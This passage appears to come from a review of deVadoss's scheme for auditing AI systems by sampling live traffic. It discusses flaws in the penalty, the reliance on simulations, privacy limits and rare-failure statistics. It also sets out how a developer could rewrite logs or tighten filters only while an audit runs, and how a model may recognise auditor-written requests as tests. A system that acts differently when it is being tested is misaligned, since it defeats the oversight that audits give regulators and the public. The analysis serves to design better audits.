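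As written, the penalty also applies to honest developers. A developer that truthfully declares equal shares of homework and medical questions still has an average score of 0.5, so if the score is multiplied by ten times the certificate's value, the developer would pay five times what the certificate is worth. A regulator could avoid this by charging only for the squared difference between the declared and observed shares. The developer's best declaration would stay the same, and an honest developer would pay almost nothing.

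### What live traffic leaves out

All of deVadoss's evidence comes from simulations, which he designed after drafting the theorems. He tested no language model. The simulations therefore show how large the effects are under his assumptions, not whether real developers or models would behave this way. He proposes a trial with a real software agent, in which some requests would be designed to show that they belong to the sample.

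The method also requires a grader the developer doesn't control. To get the answers, the auditor still has to tell the developer which requests it sampled, and a developer that keeps the only logs could rewrite those answers before handing them over. The developer should therefore publish a cryptographic commitment to its full logs before the auditor reveals the list. A developer could also tighten its filters during the audit and relax them afterwards, so the auditor needs to keep checking the configuration's digest after the audit ends.

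Privacy is a harder obstacle, because the grader has to read what real people asked, which may include details about their health, work or children. Removing names helps, but the grader often needs the other personal details to judge whether an answer was harmful. Users could agree in advance to have their conversations sampled, but people with something to hide would probably refuse, so the sample would no longer represent all traffic.

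Averages over live traffic can also hide failures that affect few people. A system might fail 15 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, but only 2 per cent of the time for everyone else. It would pass an audit that sampled 400 requests and allowed a 5 per cent failure rate about 85 per cent of the time. deVadoss calculates that certifying performance for that group alone would take 31,200 requests if the auditor sampled all users equally.

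Catastrophic requests are rarer still. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a poison, a sample of 300 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. An auditor could filter the traffic for dangerous requests and sample those more heavily, but it would have to run the filter itself. It would still see only what users asked during that period, after the product went on sale. To find out before release what a skilled attacker could get from the system, the auditor has to write its own requests, which the model may recognise as a test.
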